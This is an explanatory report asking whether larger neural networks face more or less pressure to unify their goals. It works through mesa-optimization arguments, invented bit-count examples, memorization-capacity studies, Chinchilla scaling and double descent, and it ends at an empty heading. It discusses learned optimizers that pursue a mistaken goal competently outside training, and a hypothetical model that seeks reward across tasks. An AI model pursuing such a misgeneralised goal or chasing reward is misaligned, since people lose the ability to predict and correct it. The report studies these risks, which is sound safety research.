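# Does a larger model face more or less pressure to unify its goals?

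## What the question asks and why model size might matter

A neural network trained on many tasks can learn a separate rule for each task, or it can learn one aim and a general method for working out what serves that aim in each case. Some AI safety researchers argue that training favours the single aim because it takes fewer bits to encode than a long list of rules. Compression pressure is anything in training that favours one short solution to many tasks over a separate solution for each. Informed people disagree about whether making the network larger strengthens or weakens this pressure.

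The answer matters because a model's goals affect how it behaves in situations its training never covered. A task-specific rule is a learned disposition that applies to just one task or a narrow family of tasks, so a model with only such rules has little to guide it in unfamiliar situations. A shared goal is a single represented aim that guides behaviour across many tasks, and it still applies in unfamiliar situations. If that goal is wrong, the model may pursue it there with all the competence it gained in training.

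### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. In this report, scale means the number of parameters, though data, tasks and computing power can also grow and have their own effects. Capacity is how much information the parameters can store, measured in bits. A network is overparameterized if it has more capacity than it needs to fit its training data exactly.

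A network starts training with random parameters. Its loss is a number that measures how badly it did on an example. Gradient descent computes which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats this on the next batch of examples. Nobody writes rules or goals into the network, so any structure it has comes from many of these small changes.

Developers usually train large models in several stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text or other data in an enormous dataset. In fine-tuning, developers continue training it on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the network acts and receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

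Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, follows an imaginary model, "Alex", through a sequence of training stages. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in many datasets, then to imitate what a person would do at a computer, and then goes through reinforcement learning on a deliberately broad curriculum: maths puzzles, chess and StarCraft, software, factual questions, and business advice. The source of reward varies by task (a game score, a compiler, a human judge's opinion), but the same set of parameters has to handle every task. Cotra chose this recipe because it combined only techniques already in use. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, list much the same stages for current frontier systems, and add that developers intend some of them to shape a model's values.

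### The argument that diverse training favours a shared goal

The usual source for the compression argument is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on a system's internal workings rather than its results, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in the bottle without running a search. A trained network that does run such a search is a learned optimizer, which the paper calls a "mesa-optimizer".

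"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that some tasks demand a very complicated policy, meaning a complete mapping from situations to actions, while training methods generally favor less complicated learned algorithms. Training therefore favors compressed forms of the policy. Search is one such form, because the network stores a way of finding the right action instead of a long list of right actions. For example, a general maze-solving procedure has a much smaller description length (the number of bits needed to write a solution down in a given code) than a list of every turn in a single long maze. If the selection for short descriptions is strong enough, training on that one maze could produce a network that solves all mazes. The effect should be largest where tasks differ in detail but share high-level structure, as positions in chess or Go do, and absent for a classifier that has to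 fit random noise.

The same paper contains another argument for search, which rests on diversity and does not mention description length. Suppose an environment has $N$ kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Training has a total budget of $P$ bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. Producing a network that can do $x$ bits of searching for itself costs $f(x)$ of that budget, and the remainder goes into tuning, spread over all $N$ situations. Each situation then receives

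$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x .$$

The tuning term shrinks as $N$ grows, but $x$ does not, because a network that searches while it runs can apply its whole search to the current case. If $f$ is smooth and each extra bit of search uses up more tuning than the last, the best choice satisfies $f'(x)=N$, the point where one more bit of search would use up $N$ bits of tuning. More diverse training supports more search. Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model with many questionable simplifications.

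Both arguments lead to a search procedure, but getting from there to one goal takes a further step. For this step, Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they assume search is enough structure to expect coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

Cotra makes a similar argument about compression, but it concerns a model's understanding of the world rather than its goals. She writes that a model can predict one narrow kind of text well by memorizing it, or be roughly right about many kinds by using crude statistics. To be very accurate on many kinds at once, it has to learn deeper principles, such as how cause and effect work, because there is too much to memorize and the statistics are too coarse. Cotra is much less definite about motives. Alex, her hypothetical model, might seek reward in every task, which would be a shared goal,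 or it might have a jumble of drives left over from its training history. She sees "no particular pressure" toward any one drive over others that also helped early in training.

### The argument as an inequality

Suppose there are $K$ tasks and a separate rule for each takes $r$ bits. The rules cost $K\cdot r$ bits in all. The alternative is to store a shared goal, together with the planner that turns it into actions, for $g$ bits. Each task still needs $e$ bits of its own to connect it to the goal: what counts as success here, say, and any facts that matter nowhere else. The shared solution is shorter when

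$$K\cdot r > g + K\cdot e, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad K(r-e) > g .$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are $K = 1{,}000$ tasks, $r = 2{,}000$ bits per rule, $e = 200$ bits per task, and $g = 50{,}000$ bits for the goal and planner. The separate rules take 2,000,000 bits. The shared solution takes 50,000 + 200,000 = 250,000 bits, an eighth as much. With these values, the shared solution takes fewer bits than separate rules once there are at least 28 tasks.

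The value of $e$ is the one most open to doubt. If it is 1,950 instead of 200, knowing the goal saves only 50 bits on each task, and the two solutions tie at exactly 1,000 tasks. If $e$ reaches $r$, sharing isn't worthwhile for any number of tasks. Someone who thinks a single goal would do little to determine how to write a sorting function or translate a menu is in effect claiming that $e$ is close to $r$.

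Researchers already use this kind of accounting for skills rather than goals. In *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on simulated household chores and a cooking game, both text-based, and on number puzzles. They describe an agent's successful attempts with a two-part code. Its total length is the length of a shared dictionary of reusable action patterns (explore, take, transform, deliver) plus the length of each attempt when written using that dictionary. The dictionary corresponds to $g$ and the encoded attempts to $e$. The agents did better on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks when the reward penalized successes that the dictionary encoded poorly.

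Xu and colleagues added the penalty because, they argue, rewarding success alone lets one-off solutions survive as long as they complete the training tasks. So a shorter solution can exist even if training has little tendency to find it. Their penalty applies to the pattern of actions, not to what the parameters store, which makes this an analogy to the inequality rather than a test of it.

### Where model size comes in

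The inequality does not include the number of parameters. For a fixed code, $K$, $r$, $e$ and $g$ describe the tasks and the candidate solutions, and they are the same for small and large networks. There are three ways model size can still affect which solution training produces.

One route is through storage capacity. In the invented example, a network that can store 1,000,000 bits has space for the shared solution but not for the separate rules, while one that can store 3,000,000 has space for either. Hubinger and colleagues describe how a model's size puts a hard limit on the complexity of the functions it can represent, so a training process that extracts as much performance as possible from a given capacity will favor compressed policies. A larger network therefore faces less pressure through this route. But the pressure depends on capacity relative to $K\cdot r$, so it stays roughly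 the same if developers double both the capacity and the number of tasks. Researchers can make this comparison for a real model using estimates of the bits stored per parameter.

Size may also change how strongly training favors the shorter solution when both fit the data. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to learn simpler functions among those that fit the data. It can come from an explicit penalty on the parameters, or arise unintentionally from the architecture and training method. Researchers disagree about how size affects this bias. They also disagree about what "simpler" means, because a smooth function doesn't necessarily have a short description.

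Finally, model size might matter because of the planner. A network can use a shared goal only if it can work out what the goal requires, and doing so can take many steps even when the procedure is short to write down. Hubinger and colleagues expect greater capacity to make learned optimizers easier for training to reach, provided that training has some incentive to find them, because a broader space of possible algorithms is more likely to contain one. They also note that limited computation restricts how much search a learned algorithm can do. Vendrov (2022) argues in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that search takes resources away from running a better policy directly, because gradient descent adjusts a computation with a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory.

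In a plain feedforward network, each weight acts once per pass, so a loop that repeats ten times needs ten copies of its machinery. The planner's size in bits, $g$, may therefore be far larger in the network's own code than in a programmer's. Networks that can store intermediate results and reuse them, including language models that write out their reasoning and read it back, avoid some of this duplication. If the planner needs this much space, a larger network could have room for a shared goal that a smaller one could not run at all.

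### The two positions

The argument that larger models face less pressure to unify their goals is that they have room for many separate rules. A small network lacks that room, so it has to find what its tasks have in common. Once a larger network's separate rules produce the right behaviour on every training task, the loss leaves gradient descent almost nothing to correct and creates no pressure to replace them with a planner. Humans, the standard example of a learned optimizer, are weak evidence against this view because evolution builds brains indirectly, through DNA. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this adds pressure to compress the brain's structure, which deep learning lacks because it sets each weight directly. Vendrov makes the same contrast and thinks a diffuse bundle of heuristics is a likely enough result.

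The argument for more pressure is that larger networks find simpler and more general solutions. In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), Evan Hubinger argued that among networks that fit the same training data perfectly, the larger ones often do better on new data, a pattern known as double descent. Since they all fit the training data equally well, the advantage must come from the bias of the training process. If that bias is approximately toward simplicity, the larger network has found the simpler solution, even though it has more parameters. He limited the claim to networks with zero training error and acknowledged that before that point a larger model can be the more complex one. *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021), an essay on machine learning practice, makes a cruder version of the argument about ability rather than goals. It claims that a model generalizes in proportion to how fast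 its developers can feed diverse data into a network with enough capacity.

Both views can be consistent with a large network having no need to compress. They differ on what then determines the solution it learns. As the network grows and the data stay fixed, the data constrain that solution less and the bias of training determines more of it. The spare-room view therefore holds only if that bias is weak or unrelated to description length, while the other view holds only if training has a strong bias toward short descriptions.

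### Shared knowledge, shared skill and shared goals

Tasks within one network can share knowledge, planning skill, or a goal, and arguments about one of these often use evidence for another. Shared knowledge is information that several tasks use, such as grammar or how a company's departments fit together. Shared planning skill is a general procedure for finding a sequence of actions to reach a target, whatever the target is. A shared goal supplies the target. Tasks can share knowledge and planning skill without sharing a goal, just as a consultant may use the same knowledge and methods for two clients who want opposite things.

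Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which the same skill could serve either of two goals. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training performance can't show which. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it will navigate well either way, but it will go to the doors if it seeks doors and to the red objects if it seeks red things.

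Brown and Young ran a large experimental version of this. Their agents learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small, randomly generated mazes, and most then trained again with a different target object. The 108 agents in the main analysis had all practised the same sort of navigation. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, ran each of 276 pairings 100 times, and recorded which object the agent reached first. The choices were orderly enough that a single score per object for each agent predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairings not used to fit the scores.

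However, what the agents sought depended on their training history. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour, and a preference for features of the first target persisted after training on the next, even when the new target lacked those features. An early goal that carried over into the new task also hindered the development of new ones. The agents' preferences were coherent, but they were mixtures, and training did not replace the old goal with a single new one. The result shows that skill and goals can vary separately, but it leaves the effect of scale open because the agents learned their tasks one after another and the comparison was between training histories, not network sizes.

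The distinction also changes the arithmetic in the invented example. Suppose that the planner accounts for 49,000 of the 50,000 bits in $g$, leaving 1,000 for the goal. A network that shares the planner but stores a separate target for each task, at an extra 50 bits apiece, needs 49,000 + 1,000 × 250 = 299,000 bits. Separate rules needed 2,000,000 bits and the fully shared solution 250,000. On these numbers, sharing the planner saves 1,701,000 bits, about 97% of the total saving, and sharing the goal as well saves another 49,000, so most of the pressure is toward a shared planning skill.

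## Working out whether a model has room for separate rules

Whether a network has room for separate rules depends on how many bits it can store and how many bits there are to learn. Researchers have measured the storage of small networks directly, and some developers publish the size of their models and training data, so anyone can make a rough comparison.

### How many bits a parameter stores

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained networks on random sequences, which contain no pattern to generalize from. Each sequence had 64 tokens (in ordinary text, a token is a word or part of a word), and they drew each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. Picking one of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704 bits. If a trained network gives the correct token a probability of $p$, someone who has the network needs only $\log_2(1/p)$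 more bits to specify that token. The amount stored about $n$ sequences is therefore

$$704\,n-\sum_{\text{tokens}}\log_2\frac{1}{p}.$$

This is zero for a network that guesses at random and $704n$ for one that knows every sequence perfectly.

The networks used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. As Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset, the total information each network stored rose until it reached a ceiling. For a network with 6.86 million parameters, the ceiling was about 25 million bits. The ceiling was nearly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

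For a quick count, 3.6 bits per parameter is a generous figure, because other experiments found lower ones. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. Their networks needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach this, and stored half as much with 100. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, measured 0.5 to 1 bit with random binary sequences, and Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured about 0.8 in very small networks.

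Researchers also disagree about whether storage grows in proportion to a model's size. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest transformer (the network design behind most language models) that could learn every fact in a random set. They tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier researchers had, and found that the number of parameters needed per fact kept falling as the set grew, if they left out the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. But their largest set contained about 700,000 bits, and the network that learned it had only 4,617 parameters outside the table. That is about 150 bits per parameter, far more than a 32-bit number can contain, so most of the information must have been in the table. When they counted every parameter, storage levelled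 off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. Storage therefore does seem to grow in proportion to size when the whole network is counted.

### What happens when the data exceed the room

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with deduplicated web text. This time they counted only the bits a network stored about its training passages beyond what a reference model could predict from general patterns in text. As the dataset grew, these passage-specific bits increased until the network was full and then decreased. Predictions on new text got worse as the dataset approached the network's capacity and improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded that capacity. One theory they offer is that a network with no room to store passages individually has to share information between them.

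This is good evidence that a model's size affects how much it compresses by limiting how much it can store. A larger dataset also makes patterns easier to find, which could produce some of the same improvement, but the turning point came where the data outgrew each network's capacity. The networks learned shared patterns in text, so the experiment doesn't show that a shortage of room would unify goals.

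Basareh and colleagues found that a shortage of room may not be enough to make a network unify even its knowledge of related facts. Some of their datasets had structure that a network could exploit. In one, every relation was symmetric, so if A was B's sibling, B was A's sibling. In another, some facts followed from two others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". With thorough tuning, structured sets of at least 360 facts needed smaller networks than random sets with the same number of facts. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, the structured sets needed networks just as large as the random ones, even though a shorter solution existed.

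### The invented example in parameters

In the invented example with 1,000 tasks, the separate rules take up 2,000,000 bits and the fully shared solution takes up 250,000. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with 100,000 parameters can store 360,000 bits, which is enough for the shared solution but not for the separate rules. A network with 1 million parameters can store 3.6 million bits, which is enough for either. In a network with 1 billion parameters, the separate rules take up less than 0.06% of the capacity.

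For the smaller networks, the answer depends on how many bits each parameter is assumed to store. At 2 bits per parameter, the 100,000-parameter network can't hold even the shared solution, and the separate rules fill the 1-million-parameter network exactly. Published estimates of storage per parameter differ by a factor of about seven, so if the space needed and the space available differ by less than that, the count can't settle whether the rules fit. Even at 0.5 bits per parameter, though, the separate rules would take up only 0.4% of the largest network, which has a billion parameters.

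A shortage of room favours a shared goal in particular only within a narrow range of network sizes. A shared planner with a separate target for each task takes 299,000 bits, which also fits in the 100,000-parameter network. At 3.6 bits per parameter, only networks with about 69,000 to 83,000 parameters have room for the single goal but not for the separate targets.

### Counting for pretraining

A real network also has to store everything else it learns. In pretraining, that means whatever helps it predict an enormous amount of text.

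The amount of information in that text depends on how much of it is unpredictable. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) fitted a formula to the results of 240 language-model training runs. In that fit, the loss approaches 1.82 nats per token as both the network and the dataset grow without limit. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so about 2.6 bits per token would remain unpredictable even to an ideal predictor. A network could reproduce the text exactly only by storing those bits.

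Qwen (2025), an Alibaba team that publishes its models' weights, trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. The models range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. DeepSeek (2026), another Chinese developer, trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, on 32 trillion tokens and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. The table compares the unpredictable part of the text, at 2.6 bits per token, with each model's storage, at 3.6 bits per parameter.

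| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Storage (trillion bits) | Text (trillion bits) | Text divided by storage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 0.002 | 94 | 44,000 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 0.12 | 94 | 820 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 36 trillion | 0.85 | 94 | 110 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 1.0 | 84 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 5.8 | 87 | 15 |

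With these values, a model could store all of its training text only if it trained on fewer than about 1.4 tokens per parameter. Qwen3-235B trained on about 153 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on about 21.

The estimate is rough. The 2.6-bit figure comes from a different collection of text, divided into tokens differently. The 3.6-bit figure comes from networks that use all their parameters for every token, while the three largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of them. Some of Qwen's text was generated by its own earlier models, so it may contain less new information than the token count suggests. But these errors are too small to change the result for Qwen3-235B. A parameter kept at 16 bits of precision can't store more than 16 bits, and even at that limit the text would contain 25 times as much information as the model could store. The margin is much smaller for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.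 If nine-tenths of its text were repetition, the rest would contain only about one and a half times its estimated storage.

The count supports a prediction that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made in 2019 in response to Hubinger's argument about double descent. Shah expected powerful AI systems to be severely underparameterized, with far too little capacity to fit their training data exactly. He therefore thought it would matter little whether larger networks become simpler once they reach zero training error. He also didn't think the case for learned optimizers should depend on that claim, because humans are learned optimizers and are also underparameterized.

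Large language models are usually not overparameterized during pretraining, although people often call them that because they have billions of parameters. The term compares a model's capacity with its training data, and the pretraining data are much larger. A network that sees each passage once also has little opportunity to fit that passage exactly. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (2024) explains that in a single pass every new example is independent of the current weights, so the training loss measures performance on unseen data and there is no reason to expect overfitting. Developers therefore have less need for countermeasures. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that dropout, a standard technique against overfitting that disables random parts of the network during training, made single-pass language models worse. Small networks that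 see the same examples many times can still be overparameterized, as can models fine-tuned on a small dataset.

### What one more parameter is worth

Qwen3-235B is short of room for its text as a whole, but merging the separate rules in the invented example would free almost none of its storage. Those rules would occupy 2,000,000 bits, only about one part in 420,000 of the total. A shortage of room for text therefore doesn't necessarily put a pretrained model under strong pressure to compress its rules for behaviour.

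Even a full network can store particular items exactly. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on more English text than it could hold. A few sequences in other languages had got into the data, and the model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full when given a single token. It tended to memorize the sequences with the rarest words most. The general patterns of English were little help with these sequences, so storing their details reduced the loss more.

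The pressure to compress an item therefore depends on how much the network would gain by using the freed parameters for something else. The formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted gives an estimate of this gain. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the formula in 2022, after training more than 400 models. It is often called the Chinchilla formula, after another model they trained for the same study:

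$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss per token, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The reduction in loss from one more parameter is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial N}=\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha+1}}.$$

With the data fixed, going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters divides the value of a parameter by $100^{\alpha+1}$. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ at 0.3478, which makes the divisor $100^{1.3478}$, or about 500. This result follows from the formula, but neither group of researchers calculates it.

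The figure changes little with the choice of fit. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Hoffmann's team had stopped their fitting procedure too early, but the resulting errors mainly affected $E$ and the data term, both of which disappear from the derivative. Hoffmann's original exponent of 0.3392 gives a factor of about 480. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits the same type of formula to the Chinchilla data and gets an exponent of about 0.351, which gives a factor of just over 500. Moving Besiroglu's exponent by one standard error either way gives factors of roughly 450 to 540.

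In the invented example, the shared solution saves 1,750,000 bits, the storage capacity of about 486,000 parameters. Adding that many parameters would lower the loss by about 0.00006 nats per token in a network with 1 billion parameters, and by about 0.00000012 in one with 100 billion. The loss is above 1.8 in both cases.

This calculation is the most exact form of the view that scale weakens compression pressure, and it rests on several assumptions. It assumes that the formula holds at 100 billion parameters, although Hoffmann's largest models had a little over 16 billion. It also assumes that parameters freed by merging rules are as useful as new ones added throughout the network. Finally, it assumes that the loss on ordinary text is a fair measure of the pressure to merge rules, even though a model may learn its rules for behaviour mostly in later stages of training. Gradient descent also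 moves in small steps and may find no route from separate rules to a shared one, so the real pressure could be weaker than the calculation suggests at any model size.

The total benefit of sharing also depends on the number of tasks. If developers gave the larger network 100 times as many tasks of the same kind, sharing would save about 100 times as many bits, and its total benefit would fall to about a fifth of its earlier value instead of a five-hundredth. The Chinchilla formula may also need to change. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version in which the effects of model size and data depend on each other, and that version predicts losses more accurately in most of the paper's tests. The value of a parameter would then also depend on the amount of data, so the factor of 500 would not apply to every dataset.

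### Larger models memorize more

If each parameter is worth less in a larger network, the network should keep more details that reduce the loss only slightly, such as the exact wording of a passage. Two 2022 studies of memorization found this pattern. Carlini and colleagues reported that larger language models, given the beginning of a passage from their training data, were more likely to continue it word for word. Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models memorized their data faster and could memorize a larger fraction of it before they began to overfit.

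More recent work on books also finds that larger models memorize more. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compares Meta's Llama 2 models at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The larger models reproduced more of *The Great Gatsby* and *Winnie the Pooh*. None had memorized much of *Orlando*, though the largest had again memorized the most. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports that models with 1 billion parameters recalled less text verbatim than models with 3 billion trained in the same way.

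Word-for-word reproduction is an imperfect measure of storage, because a model that predicts well can sometimes complete a passage it never saw. A common test gives the model 32 tokens and checks whether it produces the next 32 exactly. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) notes that code samples often contain boilerplate, and questions whether this test is a robust definition of memorization. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, models trained on a large enough dataset completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. Some of the increase in word-for-word reproduction with model size could therefore come from better prediction.

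Random data remove this problem. Using sequences of 100 random bits, Nguyen and colleagues found that larger networks still memorize more, and do so faster. Song and Ye found that the time needed to memorize random answers depended mainly on what fraction of the network's capacity the answers would fill. According to their fitted curve, answers that fill half the capacity take about 3,100 passes through the data, and answers that fill a twentieth take about 21. Spare room therefore makes separate storage not only possible but faster. A network with spare room won't necessarily memorize, though, since some of Song and Ye's networks learned the general rule straight away when there was one to find.

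Even this kind of memorizing used some shared mechanisms. Partway through training, Nguyen and colleagues replaced every sequence with a new random one. Accuracy fell to chance but then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start, and their largest one-layer network learned some of the new sequences after seeing them once. The network had developed a reusable way of storing sequences, and the researchers traced much of it to the attention layers, which carry information between positions in a sequence. Other layers held the particular sequences. So a network can use the same method for many items and still store the items separately, much as it might use the same planner for many tasks but keep a different target for each.

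Evidence from memorized text is harder to apply to rules for behaviour. For a random sequence or the exact wording of a novel, $e$ is close to $r$ in the inequality. Knowing the other items saves few bits, so the network can only store the item or lose it. Rules for related tasks may have a much shorter shared form. Larger models keep more passages, which shows that they have room for separate rules, but not that they would use that room when a shared solution is available. Keeping more passages is also not evidence about aims, since a model can recite a novel without being disposed to pursue anything. Larger models do not seem to give up general ability in exchange for the extra storage. In the fill-in-the-middle study, the 1-billion-parameter models recalled less text than the 3-billion-parameter models and also did worse on other tasks.

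## Checking whether larger networks prefer simpler solutions

A network large enough to learn a separate rule for each training example may still learn something more general. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained Inception, an image classifier with about 1.65 million parameters. It learned all the random labels but classified only 9.78% of new images correctly, about the same as guessing. They also trained Inception separately on the true labels, without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or altered copies of the images. It again made no mistakes on the training images, and it classified 85.75% of new images correctly.

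The network had more than enough capacity to memorize the true labels too. The training set has 50,000 images, and a random choice among ten labels contains about 3.3 bits, so the random labels contain about 166,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the network could store about 5.9 million bits, or 36 times as much. Because the network fit the random labels, we know gradient descent can find a solution that stores labels separately, but with true labels it found a more general one.

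The number of parameters doesn't explain this. A plainer network with 1.74 million parameters also fitted every true label but classified only 52.39% of new images correctly. Nor do standard measures against overfitting explain it, since Zhang and colleagues found them neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the learning algorithm generalizes well even though it does not have a simple class of models to choose from. Something in the architecture or the training method must favour some of the solutions that fit the data over others.

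Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the labels. The network still fitted every label, but its accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. It was learning the real pattern while memorizing the exceptions, so one network can contain both a general solution and a list of special cases.

For shared goals, what matters is whether this bias gets stronger as a network grows, and whether it favours solutions with a short description.

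### How double descent works

The main evidence that size strengthens the bias is double descent, in which error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed it most clearly in a very simple model. The model computes $N$ random features of an image, which never change, and adds them up with adjustable coefficients:

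$$h(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k\,\phi(x;v_k).$$

Here $\phi(x;v_k)$ is the $k$-th feature of image $x$, and training adjusts only the coefficients $a_k$. The researchers used $n = 10{,}000$ images of handwritten digits.

When $N$ is much smaller than $n$, the model can't fit every training image. Adding features improves its predictions for a while, but then the model begins to overfit. At $N=n$ it reaches the interpolation threshold, where it can only just fit the training data exactly. Essentially one set of coefficients achieves this fit, and they have to be very large because they must reproduce every accidental detail of the data using features that barely relate to it. Belkin and colleagues found that the model could not classify new images at this point.

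Beyond the threshold, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data. The researchers chose the set with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. Adding features can never raise the smallest norm, because any solution that works with $N$ features also works with $N+1$ if the new feature's coefficient is zero. As the norm fell, the error on new images also fell, eventually dropping below the lowest error from any of the smaller models.

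An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the true rule is $y=x$, and the only training example has $x=0.1$ and, because of noise, $y=0.6$. Fitting $y=ax$ to this example requires $a=6$. Adding a second feature, $z$, which equals 1 for this example, gives the model $y=ax+bz$. This model can fit the example in many ways, and the solution with the smallest norm is about $a=0.06$ and $b=0.59$. The norm falls from 6 to about 0.6, and the error in $a$ falls from 5 to about 0.94. But the solution now has two coefficients instead of one, so its description is no shorter.

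Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve for neural networks with one hidden layer. The threshold was about 40,000 parameters for 4,000 images in ten categories, or one parameter per image per category. By the same rule, a network might need a billion parameters to exactly fit a dataset with a million images and a thousand categories, which was more than many image classifiers had at the time.

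*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) found the pattern in larger networks, both for image classification with some wrong labels and for machine translation. The position of the peak depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) keeps the number of parameters fixed and adds data, and the error again peaks where the model can barely fit its training set.

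OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the work by Nakkiran and colleagues, offers an intuition for the peak. At the threshold, effectively only one model fits the training data, and forcing it to fit even a few wrong labels ruins its overall structure. A larger network can fit the data in many ways, some of them good, and gradient descent tends to find the good ones. The researchers said they did not yet understand why.

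### Hubinger's inference from size to simplicity

Hubinger expected larger networks with zero training error to be simpler because he thought gradient descent favours simple solutions. Some people thought the biases of training would stop mattering as models and datasets grew. He replied in *Inductive biases stick around* that every gain beyond the point where training error reaches zero comes from those biases.

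He expected larger networks to be more complex by the usual measure, Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces an object), because their weights contain a lot of noise. But he suspected that they would be simpler if he could count only their "essential complexity". Essential complexity is also what matters for the inequality $K(r-e)>g$, and he did not have a way to measure it.

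Hubinger suggested in 2024 that making a network larger weakens the preference for fast algorithms and gives the preference for short ones more influence. A small network can only run algorithms that need little computation, so its size imposes a preference for fast ones. A larger network can also run slower algorithms, some of which are much shorter than any fast algorithm that gives the same answers.

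This resembles the argument about norms. The shortest algorithm in a large set can't be longer than the shortest one in a smaller set inside it. But the argument works only if training picks the shortest algorithm that fits the training data, or something close to it. A larger network can also run many more long algorithms, so a process that picked at random from all the algorithms that fit might well choose a long one.

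Hubinger also argued more generally that if Occam's razor is correct, a learning method generalizes exactly as well as it approximates a preference for simplicity. Since larger networks generalize better, he concluded that they must approximate that preference better. He was treating good performance on new data as proof of simplicity. To find out whether large networks have short internal solutions, researchers need a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on performance.

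### Objections about when the effect appears

In the discussion of Hubinger's post, one commenter said that double descent appears only when people train networks far longer than necessary. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes a typical demonstration, in which networks see a set of images, 15% of them mislabeled, up to 4,000 times. Developers often use early stopping instead, ending training when performance on separate test data stops improving. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent is unlikely under practices like this, which may be why it generally doesn't show up in studies of how language models improve with size.

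Hubinger accepted that early stopping would remove the peak. He thought the more important lesson was that larger models have better biases as well as room to fit more data. The commenter thought both advantages probably grow smoothly with size, with no sudden change at the threshold.

Early stopping weakens the evidence for Hubinger's inference, because the inference compares networks that fit the training data equally well. When training stops early, the larger network may do better simply because it has learned more from the data. The same problem affects language-model pretraining, where models are usually too small to reach zero training error.

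Shah doubted that double descent is general enough to support a conclusion about large models. He noted that most of the results from Nakkiran and colleagues depended on wrong labels, usually in 10–20% of the training set, and that the peak was quite small without them. He also criticized the earlier neural-network experiments by Belkin and colleagues, who started each network below the threshold from the solution that a smaller one had found, but started those above it from scratch. When they started every network from scratch, the peak was much lower. Shah later accepted that the effect is real in some settings. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also reports that a peak at the threshold is not universal, though larger networks performed better in its experiments.

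Most of these objections are about the peak, but Hubinger's argument doesn't depend on there being one. It requires larger networks to do better on test data than smaller ones when both have zero training error, which does happen in image classification. The inference from better performance to a shorter description is more doubtful.

### What "simpler" measures

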